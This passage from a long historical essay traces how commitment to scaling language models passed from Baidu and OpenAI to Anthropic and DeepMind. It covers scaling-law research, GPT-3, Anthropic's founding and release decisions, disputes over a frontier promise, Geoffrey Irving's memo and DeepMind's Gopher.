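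Olah adds another reason in the recording, which is that forecasting would make people take safety seriously. If the team could show that AI was improving along a steady curve, warnings about powerful systems would sound less like science fiction. This motive fits the scaling-laws project well, since the project produced a set of forecasts. But Kaplan and colleagues don't mention safety in their introduction or discussion, whereas the 2017 paper on human feedback raised it on the first page. The evidence for this motive therefore comes mainly from the founders' later recollections.

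Forecasting is also a better reason for many small training runs than for one enormous run. A large run tests whether the curve continues, but it also creates the system that the forecast was supposed to warn about. Ellen adds that publishing the curves drew competitors' attention to scaling. In August 2023 Amodei conceded a limit to such forecasts, telling Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that the average error was very predictable, but that particular abilities, such as arithmetic or writing code, sometimes appeared abruptly. Those are the abilities a government would most want to know about in advance.

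After GPT-2, Amodei and Altman agreed that larger models could be more dangerous. According to Hao, Amodei concluded that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible without releasing the results immediately, so that it could use its lead over less careful rivals to make the models safe.

The plan depended on keeping the lead, but OpenAI published a detailed description of GPT-3 and began giving outside developers access to it within weeks. Ellen points out that the team relied on executives to hold the model back, at a company whose researchers expected to publish. Amodei had led the development of OpenAI's models but did not control when the company released them. He later told Big Technology that such decisions were not ones "you control just by training the models".

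The plan also made sense only if somebody else would soon have built such a model. Ellen doubts it, since Google's executives held back until ChatGPT. Hao quotes a Chinese researcher who said that nobody in China could have raised $1 billion for such a vaguely defined technology. But other companies were already building larger models before GPT-3, as a list in the paper by Brown and colleagues makes clear:

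| Model | Developer | Year | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | Google | 2017 | 213 million |
| BERT | Google | 2018 | 300 million |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | 2019 | 8 billion |
| T5 | Google | 2019 | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 175 billion |

Between the middle of 2017 and early 2020, the size of the largest model grew about eightyfold, doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, a model of 175 billion parameters would have appeared around the middle of 2021, about a year after GPT-3.

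This crude estimate probably understates the delay, because GPT-2 was part of the trend and may have encouraged later models. Each further step also cost far more than the last, so another company might have stopped. Still, the table is strong evidence that Amodei's group was not the only one scaling language models. Ellen's guess of a few years does not contradict this estimate, because it concerns a product like ChatGPT, which also required a decision to release it.

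Christiano later described a common argument at OpenAI for scaling early, which concerned "hardware overhang". The argument was that if researchers develop AI slowly while chips keep getting cheaper, there will be a huge stock of computing power available to scale up the first method that works, and AI could improve too suddenly for society to adapt. If researchers scale early, while compute is still expensive, later progress will be more gradual.

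Ellen replies that buying more chips causes manufacturers to produce more. Microsoft built new data centres for OpenAI, and Altman later sought money from the United Arab Emirates to expand chip production. If early scaling increases the supply of chips, it might leave at least as much room for sudden progress later. Ellen also notes that a company racing for profit could use the same argument.

Christiano's own judgement was mixed. About five years later, he thought the effect on hardware had been real and outweighed the safety research that a slower pace would have allowed at the time. But when a reader asked him about this, he explained that other drawbacks were larger still, such as giving the community of safety researchers less time to grow. He did not conclude that OpenAI had been right to speed up.

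### Believers and sceptics elsewhere at OpenAI

The safety team did not introduce the rest of OpenAI to scaling. Sutskever had helped create AlexNet, the image-recognition network that showed in 2012 what a large neural network could do with enough compute, and he officially directed the scaling of Transformers at OpenAI. Amodei told Patel that shortly before OpenAI started, Sutskever said to him that the models "just want to learn", meaning that they will improve if researchers supply good data, make them large enough and avoid numerical mistakes. Amodei had already seen this in speech recognition, and he said the remark persuaded him that the pattern was much more general.

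Radford's influence is easier to date. Amodei said he already had an abstract idea that predicting text could teach a model almost anything, but that GPT-1 was what "solidified and convinced" him. With a little extra training, GPT-1 could do many tasks besides predicting text. Radford co-led the GPT work with Amodei and was not one of his safety researchers. Brown and colleagues credit Radford with first demonstrating that a language model can learn a task from a few examples in its input, which is called few-shot learning and was the main subject of their paper.

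The other credits for GPT-3 are similarly mixed. Brown, Mann, Amodei and four others built the large models and their training infrastructure. Rewon Child and Scott Gray contributed a more efficient form of the Transformer, and six engineers adapted OpenAI's computer clusters to run the largest models. Irving and Christiano were not authors, but Brown and colleagues thank them for "early discussions of language model scaling". Irving had therefore discussed scaling at OpenAI before he argued for large language models at DeepMind.

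The executives who backed Amodei's request for chips had different reasons from his, and none of their reasons depended on RLHF or forecasting. Hao writes that Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling Transformers, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the biggest bet possible.

Many people at OpenAI had doubted that language would lead anywhere until they saw GPT-2. OpenAI had also spent heavily on robotics, where broken and unreliable hardware kept slowing the work. GPT-2 looked better partly because the alternative, a robotic hand, was so expensive.

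Amodei's claim to Fortune that his group believed in scaling more than most of their colleagues is therefore plausible, but the difference was one of degree. The safety team contributed in particular by measuring how scaling worked, arguing for an unusually large jump in scale and helping to carry it out. A departing member could take the measurements and the experience to another laboratory.

### What Baidu already knew

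Amodei's belief in scaling began at Baidu, which he joined in November 2014. Baidu had given the researcher Andrew Ng a $100 million AI budget, and Ng's group asked Amodei to help build the best speech-recognition system possible. He told Patel that this was lucky, because an academic researcher has to come up with a clever new idea, while he could add more layers, data or training and see what happened.

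Amodei and his colleagues published one of these experiments in *Deep Speech 2* (2015). They trained the same network, with 68 million parameters, on different amounts of English speech and counted the percentage of words it got wrong:

| Hours of speech | Error on ordinary recordings | Error on noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23% | 50.97% |
| 1,200 | 13.80% | 22.99% |
| 2,400 | 11.65% | 20.41% |
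| 6,000 | 9.51% | 15.90% |
| 12,000 | 8.46% | 13.59% |

More data helped every time, but the gains shrank. On ordinary recordings, increasing the data from 120 hours to 1,200 cut the error by 53%, while going from 1,200 to 12,000 cut it by 39%. One likely reason is that the network stayed the same size and was running out of capacity.

Baidu's researchers later studied the pattern much more thoroughly in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), using about 50 years of processor time to test translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they took a network that performed well and trained it on increasingly large portions of its training data. They also looked for the best network size for each amount of data.

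In all four areas, error followed a power law:

error ≈ α × m^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant for the task, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly error falls. In theory β should have been −0.5 or −1, but on real tasks it was usually between −0.07 and −0.35. For translation it was about −0.128, so doubling the data reduced the error by about 8%, compared with the 29% expected if β had been −0.5.

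Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended more data and compute as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, since that search depended on unreliable flashes of insight. In 2025, Sutskever gave Patel almost the same explanation for why companies had adopted scaling.

Kaplan and colleagues described Baidu's paper and a later study as perhaps the closest work to their own. They disagreed with Baidu's paper about how quickly datasets should grow with model size, and extended its method to Transformers and total training compute. But anyone who read the paper in December 2017 could have learned the central idea more than two years before OpenAI published its scaling laws. The paper is therefore a plausible common cause of later beliefs at OpenAI, Google and DeepMind, though its existence does not prove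 that people there relied on it.

Future founders of Anthropic also learned of Baidu's work through their own reading and friendships. In the founders' recording, a former journalist, evidently Jack Clark, remembers printing out Amodei's Baidu papers to read at home before he left journalism for AI in 2016. Amodei recalls repeatedly showing Kaplan, an old friend, the results of AI models until Kaplan agreed that the models were very general. These friendships and papers would have existed without OpenAI, but working together there gave the group far more evidence.

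Baidu had published evidence for scaling and could afford a good deal of compute, but it did not concentrate its resources on scaling or build a GPT-3. Greg Diamos, who had urged Baidu to hire Amodei and later co-wrote the 2017 study, told Big Technology that scaling was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. But fights over technology and resources broke up the AI group. When GPT-3 appeared, Baidu treated large language models as one more addition to its research, according to Hao. Baidu's example supports Hao's view that OpenAI's willingness to spend was unusual, even if its belief in scaling was not.

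### Dating the "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei is uncertain when he wrote his "Big Blob of Compute" document. If he wrote it in 2017, he had a general theory of scaling before OpenAI released any GPT model. If he wrote it after GPT-1's release in June 2018, that model could have influenced it.

Two other remarks in Amodei's 2026 interview with Patel fit the earlier date somewhat better. He spoke of Radford "doing GPT-1" in 2017, so he may have been thinking of the months before its release, when only colleagues could see the work. He also said that *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton, came out a couple of years after his own document. Sutton published the essay in March 2019, less than a year after GPT-1's release, so a gap of a couple of years would place the document before that release. But people often misjudge such intervals, and it is safest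 to date the document between 2017 and the second half of 2018.

Sutton argued that methods which make good use of growing compute eventually beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. Amodei regards this as basically the same as his own hypothesis. The essay cannot have inspired GPT-2, which OpenAI had announced the month before, but it may have helped persuade others afterwards. People could also agree with it without favouring language models. Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, said Sutton was unconvinced by such models because a system that truly learned as people do would not need so much data or special training for each skill.

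## The move from OpenAI to Anthropic

Around the end of 2020, several people who had built GPT-3 left OpenAI and started Anthropic. Anthropic is the most likely place for staff moves to have spread OpenAI's commitment to scaling, because the founders brought their methods to a new company with no older research programme to defend or sceptical managers to persuade.

### Who left

Big Technology dates the departures to December 2020. The Greek newspaper To Vima (2026) carries a Wall Street Journal account, drawn from interviews with current and former staff of both companies, which puts the group at Dario and Daniela Amodei and nearly a dozen others. InterCapital (2026), an investment firm, names seven co-founders, all of them from OpenAI:

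| Founder | Work at OpenAI | Author of the scaling-law paper | Author of the GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Led the safety team, then research, including GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Yes | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei | Managed engineers and recruiting, co-led the language project, later ran safety and policy | No | No |
| Jared Kaplan | Led the scaling-law research with McCandlish, part-time | Yes | Yes |
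| Sam McCandlish | Led the scaling-law research with Kaplan | Yes | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Helped build GPT-3 and its training infrastructure | Yes | Yes |
| Jack Clark | Directed policy | No | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Studied what happens inside neural networks | No | No |

Four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the scaling-law paper, and five co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. Ellen also calls Benjamin Mann, the GPT-3 paper's second author, a founder, which would raise the GPT-3 count to six of eight.

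Anthropic's founders were a minority of the researchers credited on both papers. The scaling-law paper had ten authors, including four of the founders. The GPT-3 paper had 31, including five founders, or six counting Mann. Radford and Sutskever stayed at OpenAI for several more years. So the departures gave a second company much of OpenAI's knowledge, and OpenAI kept it too.

Author lists also omit people who mattered. Daniela Amodei is on neither paper, yet To Vima reports that she led the language project jointly with Radford. Belief in scaling had spread well beyond the researchers who fitted the curves. Clark, who worked on policy, told Big Technology that Anthropic's early progress had felt inevitable to people inside the company: "We've done scaling laws. We could see the path to the models getting good."

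### Why they left

Accounts of the split disagree about its cause, but none of them describes a quarrel over whether to scale.

Dario Amodei said in a 2024 interview with Fridman that it was false that the group left OpenAI because it disliked the deal with Microsoft. He explained that they left because it was "incredibly unproductive to try and argue with someone else's vision". The interview is quoted by UWCISA (2026), the blog of a research centre at the University of Waterloo. He gave much the same answer in June 2026. Business Today (2026) quotes him saying that each side should do things its own way, and that the market and public opinion would decide between them.

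Amodei's notes from the time complicate his remark about Microsoft. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, he wanted OpenAI's charter to contain a "merge and assist" clause. If another company got closer than OpenAI to building safe general intelligence, OpenAI would have to stop competing and give that company its resources. This was his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger.

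Amodei stayed for more than a year after that, so the veto alone did not drive him out, but it may have added to a wider loss of trust. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to board members about how Altman had handled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3. They believed he had settled each decision in advance while letting opponents think they still had a say.

The Journal's account gives more weight to personal grievances, some from long before GPT-3. In 2017 Musk asked for a list of what every employee had contributed, and 10% to 20% of the 60 staff, including a future founder of Anthropic, then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. Later that year Brockman suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei considered this close to treason and thought about quitting.

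After Radford's early GPT work, Brockman wanted to join the language project. Both Amodeis refused to have him, and Daniela offered to resign as its co-leader if Altman insisted. Dario also felt that Altman and Brockman gave him too little credit. At a 2020 meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused the siblings of organising complaints to the board against him. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes Altman's milder version from the New Yorker, that he had accused them only of "political behavior". When Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay, Dario demanded to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman.

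These accounts are compatible. A person who thinks general intelligence is near will care a great deal about who controls it, so a dispute over power at OpenAI was also a dispute over safety. Hao reaches a similar but harsher conclusion, writing that Amodei acted partly on principle and partly because he wanted more control over how AI developed.

The group does seem to have left when it did because it believed in scaling. One person who went with Amodei told Hao that scaling laws meant the cost of training leading models would keep "going up and up and up", and so "we're on a clock". If the group waited, a new company might never be able to afford to catch up. The source is anonymous and spoke years later, but the reasoning follows directly from the curves that Kaplan and McCandlish had published that January. It also explains why people who distrusted OpenAI's commercial turn immediately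 sought investors themselves.

### What they kept and what they changed

In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two kinds. Market companies, in which he included OpenAI, expected to improve the world by selling products. Public-good companies would do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of general intelligence. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market, according to To Vima.

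The memo was about what a company should do with powerful models, on the assumption that it would have them. Big Technology describes Anthropic's early plan in similar terms. The company would build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure competitors to do the same, and publish what it learned, except for the core technical details of its models.

*Core Views on AI Safety*, the strategy statement of March 2023, gives the reasoning at length. Anthropic starts from the belief that AI's impact could rival that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and might begin within a decade. It admits that nearly everyone who has said such a thing about their own work has been wrong, "often laughably so". The statement then argues for scaling in three steps:

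1. The worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei had studied at OpenAI.
3. Safety researchers therefore need access to models near the frontier, meaning the most capable that anyone has built.

This extends the argument for scaling that the safety team had made at OpenAI. Anthropic concedes in the statement that the approach involves a difficult trade-off, because safety researchers who build such models may hasten the arrival of dangerous ones. If making AI safe proved extremely hard, Anthropic said, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could stop. Critics have since complained that the company never explained what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

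The forecasting work also continued. Clark listed the policy team's activities in a forum reply, which Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, posted for him. The first was teaching policymakers how AI systems improve with scale and what this means for safety. Much of the briefing material came from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a February 2022 paper that Clark had largely written with his colleague Deep Ganguli. This supports the founders' claim that they had wanted scaling laws partly as a warning. The evidence for that motive at OpenAI was mostly recollection, but by early 2023 Clark could describe meetings in which his team was using forecasts this way.

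The biggest change was in publication. Competitors had learned a great deal from OpenAI's scaling-law and GPT-3 papers about how to build large models. *Core Views* said that Anthropic would generally not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This left competitors with less to copy from Anthropic than they had once had from OpenAI. Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy, since it would soon be selling its models, and outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart.

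The founders also gained control over releases. Other people had decided when OpenAI would release GPT-3, but at Anthropic, Amodei could carry out his earlier plan to scale quickly and delay release. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling access to Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

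This delay is the best evidence that the founders were not simply trying to win a race. A chatbot released in the summer of 2022 might have brought Anthropic the fame and customers that went to OpenAI. But the delay affected only the model's public release, so it did not reduce Anthropic's commitment to scaling.

Hao writes that Anthropic differed from OpenAI in style and hardly at all in substance, since it too pursued scale, became secretive and praised cooperation while competing. This is a fair description of Anthropic's research programme, but it is less fair on releases, because the founders had complained about OpenAI's release decisions and made a different one even though it put them at a real disadvantage.

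### The leaked pitch

In April 2023, a month after *Core Views*, TechCrunch reported on a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company planned a model, provisionally called "Claude-Next", which it said would be ten times as capable as the most powerful AI then available. Building it would cost $1 billion over 18 months, about eight times what Anthropic had raised in its first large funding round.

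Anthropic estimated in the document that training would take around 10^25 FLOP, roughly thirty times as much as GPT-3 had needed. It also mentioned clusters of tens of thousands of chips. A few years earlier, many of Amodei's colleagues at OpenAI had thought his request for ten thousand was absurd. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

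The pitch to investors is better evidence of how Anthropic meant to spend the money than of what the company would achieve, because promises about the future in a sales document deserve little trust. It shows a commitment to scaling in the full sense, with a budget, a compute target and a deadline. It also includes the reasoning that Hao's source remembered from 2020, that costs would rise until latecomers could no longer compete.

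Some of Anthropic's supporters felt the company had misled them. Ellen complains that they learned of the plan from a journalist, after hearing for two years that Anthropic would be careful about demonstrating new capabilities.

### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

The complaint grew much stronger in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The company said the new model family "sets new industry benchmarks" and that Opus beat its peers on most of the common tests. This surprised many people who followed AI safety, because they thought Anthropic had promised never to release a model that outperformed its competitors.

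Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic's first round, had come away from a conversation with Amodei believing in a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern then disclosed that he had talked to Amodei about the company's scaling policy in late October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would invest heavily and train models at or beyond the frontier for its own research, but "would only release access to second-best models" and would wait for a competitor to move first. One of the company's critics later reported that Nishad Singh, an executive at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another early investor, had the same impression as Moskovitz.

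Anthropic's staff dispute that any of this was a promise. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, said he had studied the company's strategy before joining and never concluded that it would stay behind the frontier. He remembered a vaguer intention to think carefully about releases and to advance capabilities only for the sake of safety work. When a forum writer raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees at a social event, some said that it "was never an explicit commitment", though it might have been the working strategy for a time.

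The public statements from those years are closer to Hubinger's version, but they help explain the misunderstanding, if it was one. In an early summary of the plan, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that Anthropic would train "near-cutting-edge models" and wanted experience of building safe AI "without making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)". On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk charity, Amodei said that Anthropic should not be "racing ahead" or building far bigger models than other companies, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In August 2023 he told Patel that other companies had caused the recent acceleration, and that Anthropic had then done many things "to stay on the frontier".

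"Near", "close to" and "on" the frontier could mean three different policies. None of these remarks is a binding promise, and a person could honestly have made all of them while intending to release a model like Claude 3. But someone who heard that advancing capabilities would make things worse could reasonably expect the company to avoid advancing them.

Claude 3 may not have advanced the frontier at all. One of Anthropic's defenders pointed out that, except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it did little better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. It did worse than one of OpenAI's newer versions of GPT-4. On those figures, Anthropic could have kept even the promise that Moskovitz remembered, which was not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier. This defence is awkward for the company because it works only if Anthropic exaggerated in its own announcement.

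Some critics argued that the investor pitch showed Amodei had misled somebody, since he could not honestly have promised investors an unbeatable lead and promised Moskovitz never to take one. Gwern disagreed, arguing that a company could train the best model in the world but sell only its second-best, and that holding the best one back would discourage new competitors. If a competitor spent $10 billion to catch up, he said, Anthropic would release a better model or lower its price. A critic replied that investors were unlikely to put billions into a company that had sworn never to offer the best product. Gwern answered that OpenAI had raised even larger sums while advising investors to think of their money as a donation.

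Most likely, Amodei did describe a policy of cautious releases in 2022, and some of his listeners took it for a firm promise. Moskovitz and Gwern, who are very different people, understood him in roughly the same way. Nobody has produced a written commitment. The policy also made most sense before ChatGPT, when holding back a model could still delay public excitement about AI. If Anthropic later changed its mind, it did not say so clearly, and the impression of restraint probably helped it recruit staff who worried about racing. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic tied further scaling to safety measures but did not say whether the earlier intention still applied. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted a new statement from the company that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

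Moskovitz, Gwern, Hubinger and Amodei all say Anthropic meant to build models at or near the frontier, and they disagree only about which ones it would sell. Their agreement matters to the claim that OpenAI's scaling culture shaped Anthropic. The plan Gwern describes is also very close to the one Amodei had urged OpenAI to adopt after GPT-2.

### Ellen's case against the founders

Ellen argues that from the beginning the founders "acted in effect as moderate accelerationists". He means they repeatedly chose actions that sped up AI or made its development harder to stop, and justified these with faulty safety arguments. One reader objected that "accelerationist" normally describes people who want faster technology for its own sake, or who hope to hasten the collapse of society. Ellen then reworded his introduction to make clear that he was judging the effects of the founders' actions, whatever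 their intentions.

He lists five courses of action: scaling GPT at OpenAI, founding a company to compete with it, lobbying for weak regulation, working with the American military, and campaigning about distant risks while neglecting harms that would be expensive to fix. His argument rests mainly on the first two. He thinks each sped up AI so much that nothing the founders did later could make up for it.

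Ellen also sees a pattern in which people who distrusted DeepMind under Google started OpenAI, and people who distrusted OpenAI under Altman started Anthropic. Each time, the founders attracted staff and early money by talking about safety, then came to depend on a large technology company. By this account, fear of what a rival would do with scaling led the founders to spread it, in addition to any beliefs they had picked up from colleagues.

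Ellen warns that his essay is "not a balanced analysis" and says he wrote it to supply a missing counter-argument. He admits that leaving out the good things Anthropic's staff have done "feels unfair". He also corrects the essay's impression that Amodei's circle built GPT by themselves, and acknowledges Sutskever's and Radford's roles.

His conclusion depends heavily on his belief that controlling a general intelligence well enough to keep it safe is impossible, which many of his opponents reject. In his view, no amount of safety research could therefore justify speeding up AI. Someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable could accept every fact in the essay and still approve of Anthropic.

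The evidence for his second course of action is thinner than for his first. The work on GPT-2 and GPT-3 plainly gave OpenAI something that others lacked. Ellen gives three examples of Anthropic competing on capabilities: a 2023 Claude model that could read 100,000 tokens at once, when ChatGPT could read about 33,000; the release of Claude 3 Opus; and an October 2024 system that could operate a computer's browser. He concedes that none of them was a major advance. If Anthropic accelerated AI in those years, it must have done so mainly by frightening competitors into moving faster, but Ellen gives no example of OpenAI or Google changing a plan because of Claude.

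### Two replies

Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments that he had joined Anthropic in 2021 because he thought it was an extraordinarily good way to help AI turn out well, and that he still thought so. He called the essay one-sided and uncharitable and said many of its factual claims were wrong. He also said that, in his experience, Hao was not a reliable source on Anthropic. He disagreed with Ellen about whether the company had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy.

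He did not identify the errors, saying that he lacked the time and that much of what he knew was not public. His reply is therefore limited evidence, though it does count against any suggestion that the staff had simply stopped asking questions. Before joining, he had written down conditions under which he would resign, and he later added others. They include serious violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition, without a good replacement, of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He had also resolved not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay.

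The other reply came from Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype and invested in Anthropic's first round. Ellen had suggested that the company would have struggled to start without Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn was sure it would not have. He wrote that the founders could have raised as much from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, as several other companies started by former OpenAI staff had done. He thought the founders had preferred investors like him because they did not want profit to dominate their early strategy. He acknowledged that his name might have helped them recruit.

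Tallinn has an interest in this answer, since it makes him less responsible for whatever Anthropic does. But it agrees with what he was saying two years before Ellen's essay. In Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". That strategy makes sense only if investors who didn't care would otherwise have taken his place. He also said he had come to think it had failed.

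Other early investors said the founders made the company worth backing. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told Big Technology that he had essentially no data on Anthropic's market or product and based his decision on Amodei himself. Amodei told investors that his team could build the best models at a tenth of the usual cost. FTX later invested a reported $500 million in non-voting shares. But Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in the first round because he did not want to signal that starting another AI laboratory was a good idea.

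If Tallinn is right, his defence of himself strengthens the case that staff carried OpenAI's scaling culture to Anthropic. It would mean that the money was replaceable but investors could not easily have found such a team elsewhere. The team was valuable largely because of what its members had learned and proved at OpenAI.

### Whose programme was it?

The people who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic believed in scaling before and after the move, and Anthropic had no earlier strategy for them to change. Influence normally means one party changing another, so "continuation" describes much of what happened better than "influence" does.

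But the founders' programme did not all come from one place. Amodei had begun to form his belief in scaling at Baidu, before he joined OpenAI. Sutskever and Radford then strengthened it, and both stayed at OpenAI when he left.

The recipe owed far more to OpenAI. Nobody could have learned to train a model of 175 billion parameters at Baidu in 2015. Anthropic's founders learned it at OpenAI, on a supercomputer that Microsoft paid for, alongside dozens of colleagues, many of whom never joined Anthropic. This is a clear case of transfer by staff. The founders closely resemble the engineers in the semiconductor studies who kept building on their former employers' work.

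The resources were new. No compute or money moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, although GPT-3's success surely made investors readier to listen.

A document from November 2019 offers some evidence on whether the culture belonged to OpenAI or to the people who left. In it, Altman told the board that he was promoting Amodei and that Amodei had agreed not to disparage colleagues' projects he didn't believe in, To Vima reports. OpenAI was still pursuing several approaches, and Amodei was known for disparaging those he thought mistaken. This and his demand for all ten thousand chips suggest that his group was pushing OpenAI to focus on language models alone at least as much as it was adopting that focus from the company.

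OpenAI, however, kept building larger models after the split and released ChatGPT less than two years later. This suggests that the commitment to scaling was not limited to the people who left. By the end of 2020, then, both groups were committed to scaling, and neither needed the other to continue.

Without OpenAI, Amodei would probably still have believed in scaling, and he had thought about founding a company even before he went to Baidu. It is much harder to see how he would have assembled six colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 with him, or persuaded anyone to fund them. OpenAI therefore made it possible for him to found Anthropic, and to do so early, even if it did not give him his central idea.

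The clearest influence inside Anthropic was on people with no connection to OpenAI. Hatfield-Dodds was halfway through a doctorate on software testing when he joined, and he soon explained publicly why safety research needed models near the cutting edge. He could be evidence that the founders' programme had spread to new people, but he chose Anthropic because he already found its plan convincing, as presumably did many other applicants.

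## Geoffrey Irving's memo and DeepMind's Gopher

If any one person brought OpenAI's commitment to scaling to DeepMind, it was probably Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019. Anthropic's founders could plan their company around scaling from the start, but DeepMind was nine years old and already had a research programme when Irving joined. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thought language models were more or less a dead end. Yet in December 2021 DeepMind published a paper on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Irving was listed last among the paper's 80 authors, a place that machine-learning researchers usually give to a senior colleague who guided the work.

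### Hao's account of the memo

In a brief account, Hao writes that Irving, a former research lead on safety at OpenAI, brought a memo with him from there and circulated it soon after he arrived at DeepMind. In it he argued for scaling large language models and for what Hao calls the pure language hypothesis, roughly the idea that a system can become generally intelligent by learning from language alone. She writes that GPT-3 "convinced the lab to allocate more resources" to this kind of research.

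So Hao names two causes but credits only GPT-3 with moving resources. Her word "more" implies that DeepMind was already putting some resources into language models. Ellen quotes the same passage but concludes that GPT-3 woke up researchers at other laboratories. He doesn't comment on the memo, although it would fit his argument that safety researchers sped up AI.

Hao writes that Irving's arrival "roughly" coincided with the launch of GPT-3 for outside developers, but that launch came in June 2020, eight months after he joined. The gap helps separate the memo's influence from GPT-3's. DeepMind's managers had about seven months to act on the memo before OpenAI announced GPT-3, and Hao does not report that they did.

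The memo could still have helped some of Irving's new colleagues grasp the importance of GPT-3 more quickly. He had taken part in early discussions at OpenAI about scaling language models, and he arrived at DeepMind before OpenAI had published its scaling laws. His colleagues could have learned from him what OpenAI expected of larger models a few months before they could read it in a paper.

The memo is not public. Hao does not quote it or name anyone who read it, and it is unclear from her account whether Irving wrote it for OpenAI's staff or DeepMind's. Irving and his colleagues do not appear to have publicly confirmed or disputed the story.

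### What Irving said in 2022

Three years before Hao's book came out, Irving told Filan that he had started on language with Christiano and Amodei at OpenAI and had "carried that forward at DeepMind", scaling up models and then tuning them for safety methods. This fits Hao's picture of a researcher who arrived already wanting to build larger language models. But when Irving described the move, he did not mention a memo or claim to have changed anyone's mind.

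Irving's reasons were also narrower than the pure language hypothesis, and someone could accept them while doubting that language alone leads to general intelligence. He argued that whatever task an AI system performs, people will need language to tell it what they want and to check its reasons. A safety researcher who studies robots therefore has to deal with both robotics and language. Irving chose language models so that he would have fewer problems to solve at once, and he expected to apply the same methods later to models that also handle images.

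At DeepMind, Irving continued the safety research he had begun at OpenAI. He and his OpenAI colleagues had chosen summarising as a test task partly because a judge seemed to need only the article. He later realised that a judge may also need outside knowledge, because a good summary can explain jargon or convert a currency. That was one reason for building GopherCite, a version of Gopher that supports its answers with quotations people can check. In another project, he and his colleagues had one language model write perhaps a million questions designed to trick a second model into behaving badly. A classifier then picked out the replies that a person should look at.

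This is a well-documented case of transfer by staff, but Irving brought a programme of safety research. Like many of the recruits in Singh and Agrawal's patent study, he kept building on his own earlier ideas. That does not show that DeepMind's managers adopted his views.

Irving told Filan that his work risked speeding up general intelligence, and this admission deserves some weight because it does not flatter him. But he was talking about methods for getting good behaviour out of a model with only a little human guidance, which could make any AI system more useful, and not about whether he had persuaded DeepMind to scale.

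### What DeepMind built

Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, describe six models, from one with 44 million parameters up to Gopher. DeepMind trained all six on the same dataset and for the same 300 billion tokens, so that differences between them would come from their size and the compute used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for every token:

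6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is somewhat more than one and a half times what GPT-3 took.

Training Gopher was a serious engineering problem. Its parameters, and the records that the training procedure kept for each one, took up 2.5 tebibytes of memory. Each core of the Google chips that DeepMind used had 16 gibibytes, so it would have taken 160 cores just to store this data. DeepMind split the work within groups of 1,024 chips and linked several groups together.

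Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks. It did better than earlier language models on 100 of the 124 tasks where they could compare them. On exam questions from 57 subjects, it scored 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. In September 2021, forecasters competing for prizes had expected AI to reach 60% between June 2022 and June 2023.

Gopher also beat the best of the five smaller models by more than 25% on 79 tasks and by a smaller margin on 57, but showed no gain on the other 16. Size helped most with subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine and the humanities. It helped much less with mathematics and logic, and Gopher did worse than a smaller model in abstract algebra.

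Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. They also called their focus on Transformers "likely a transitory stage" before more efficient designs. One such design looked up relevant passages in its training text while making predictions. It had 7 billion parameters and predicted text about as well as GPT-3, using less than a tenth of the training compute.

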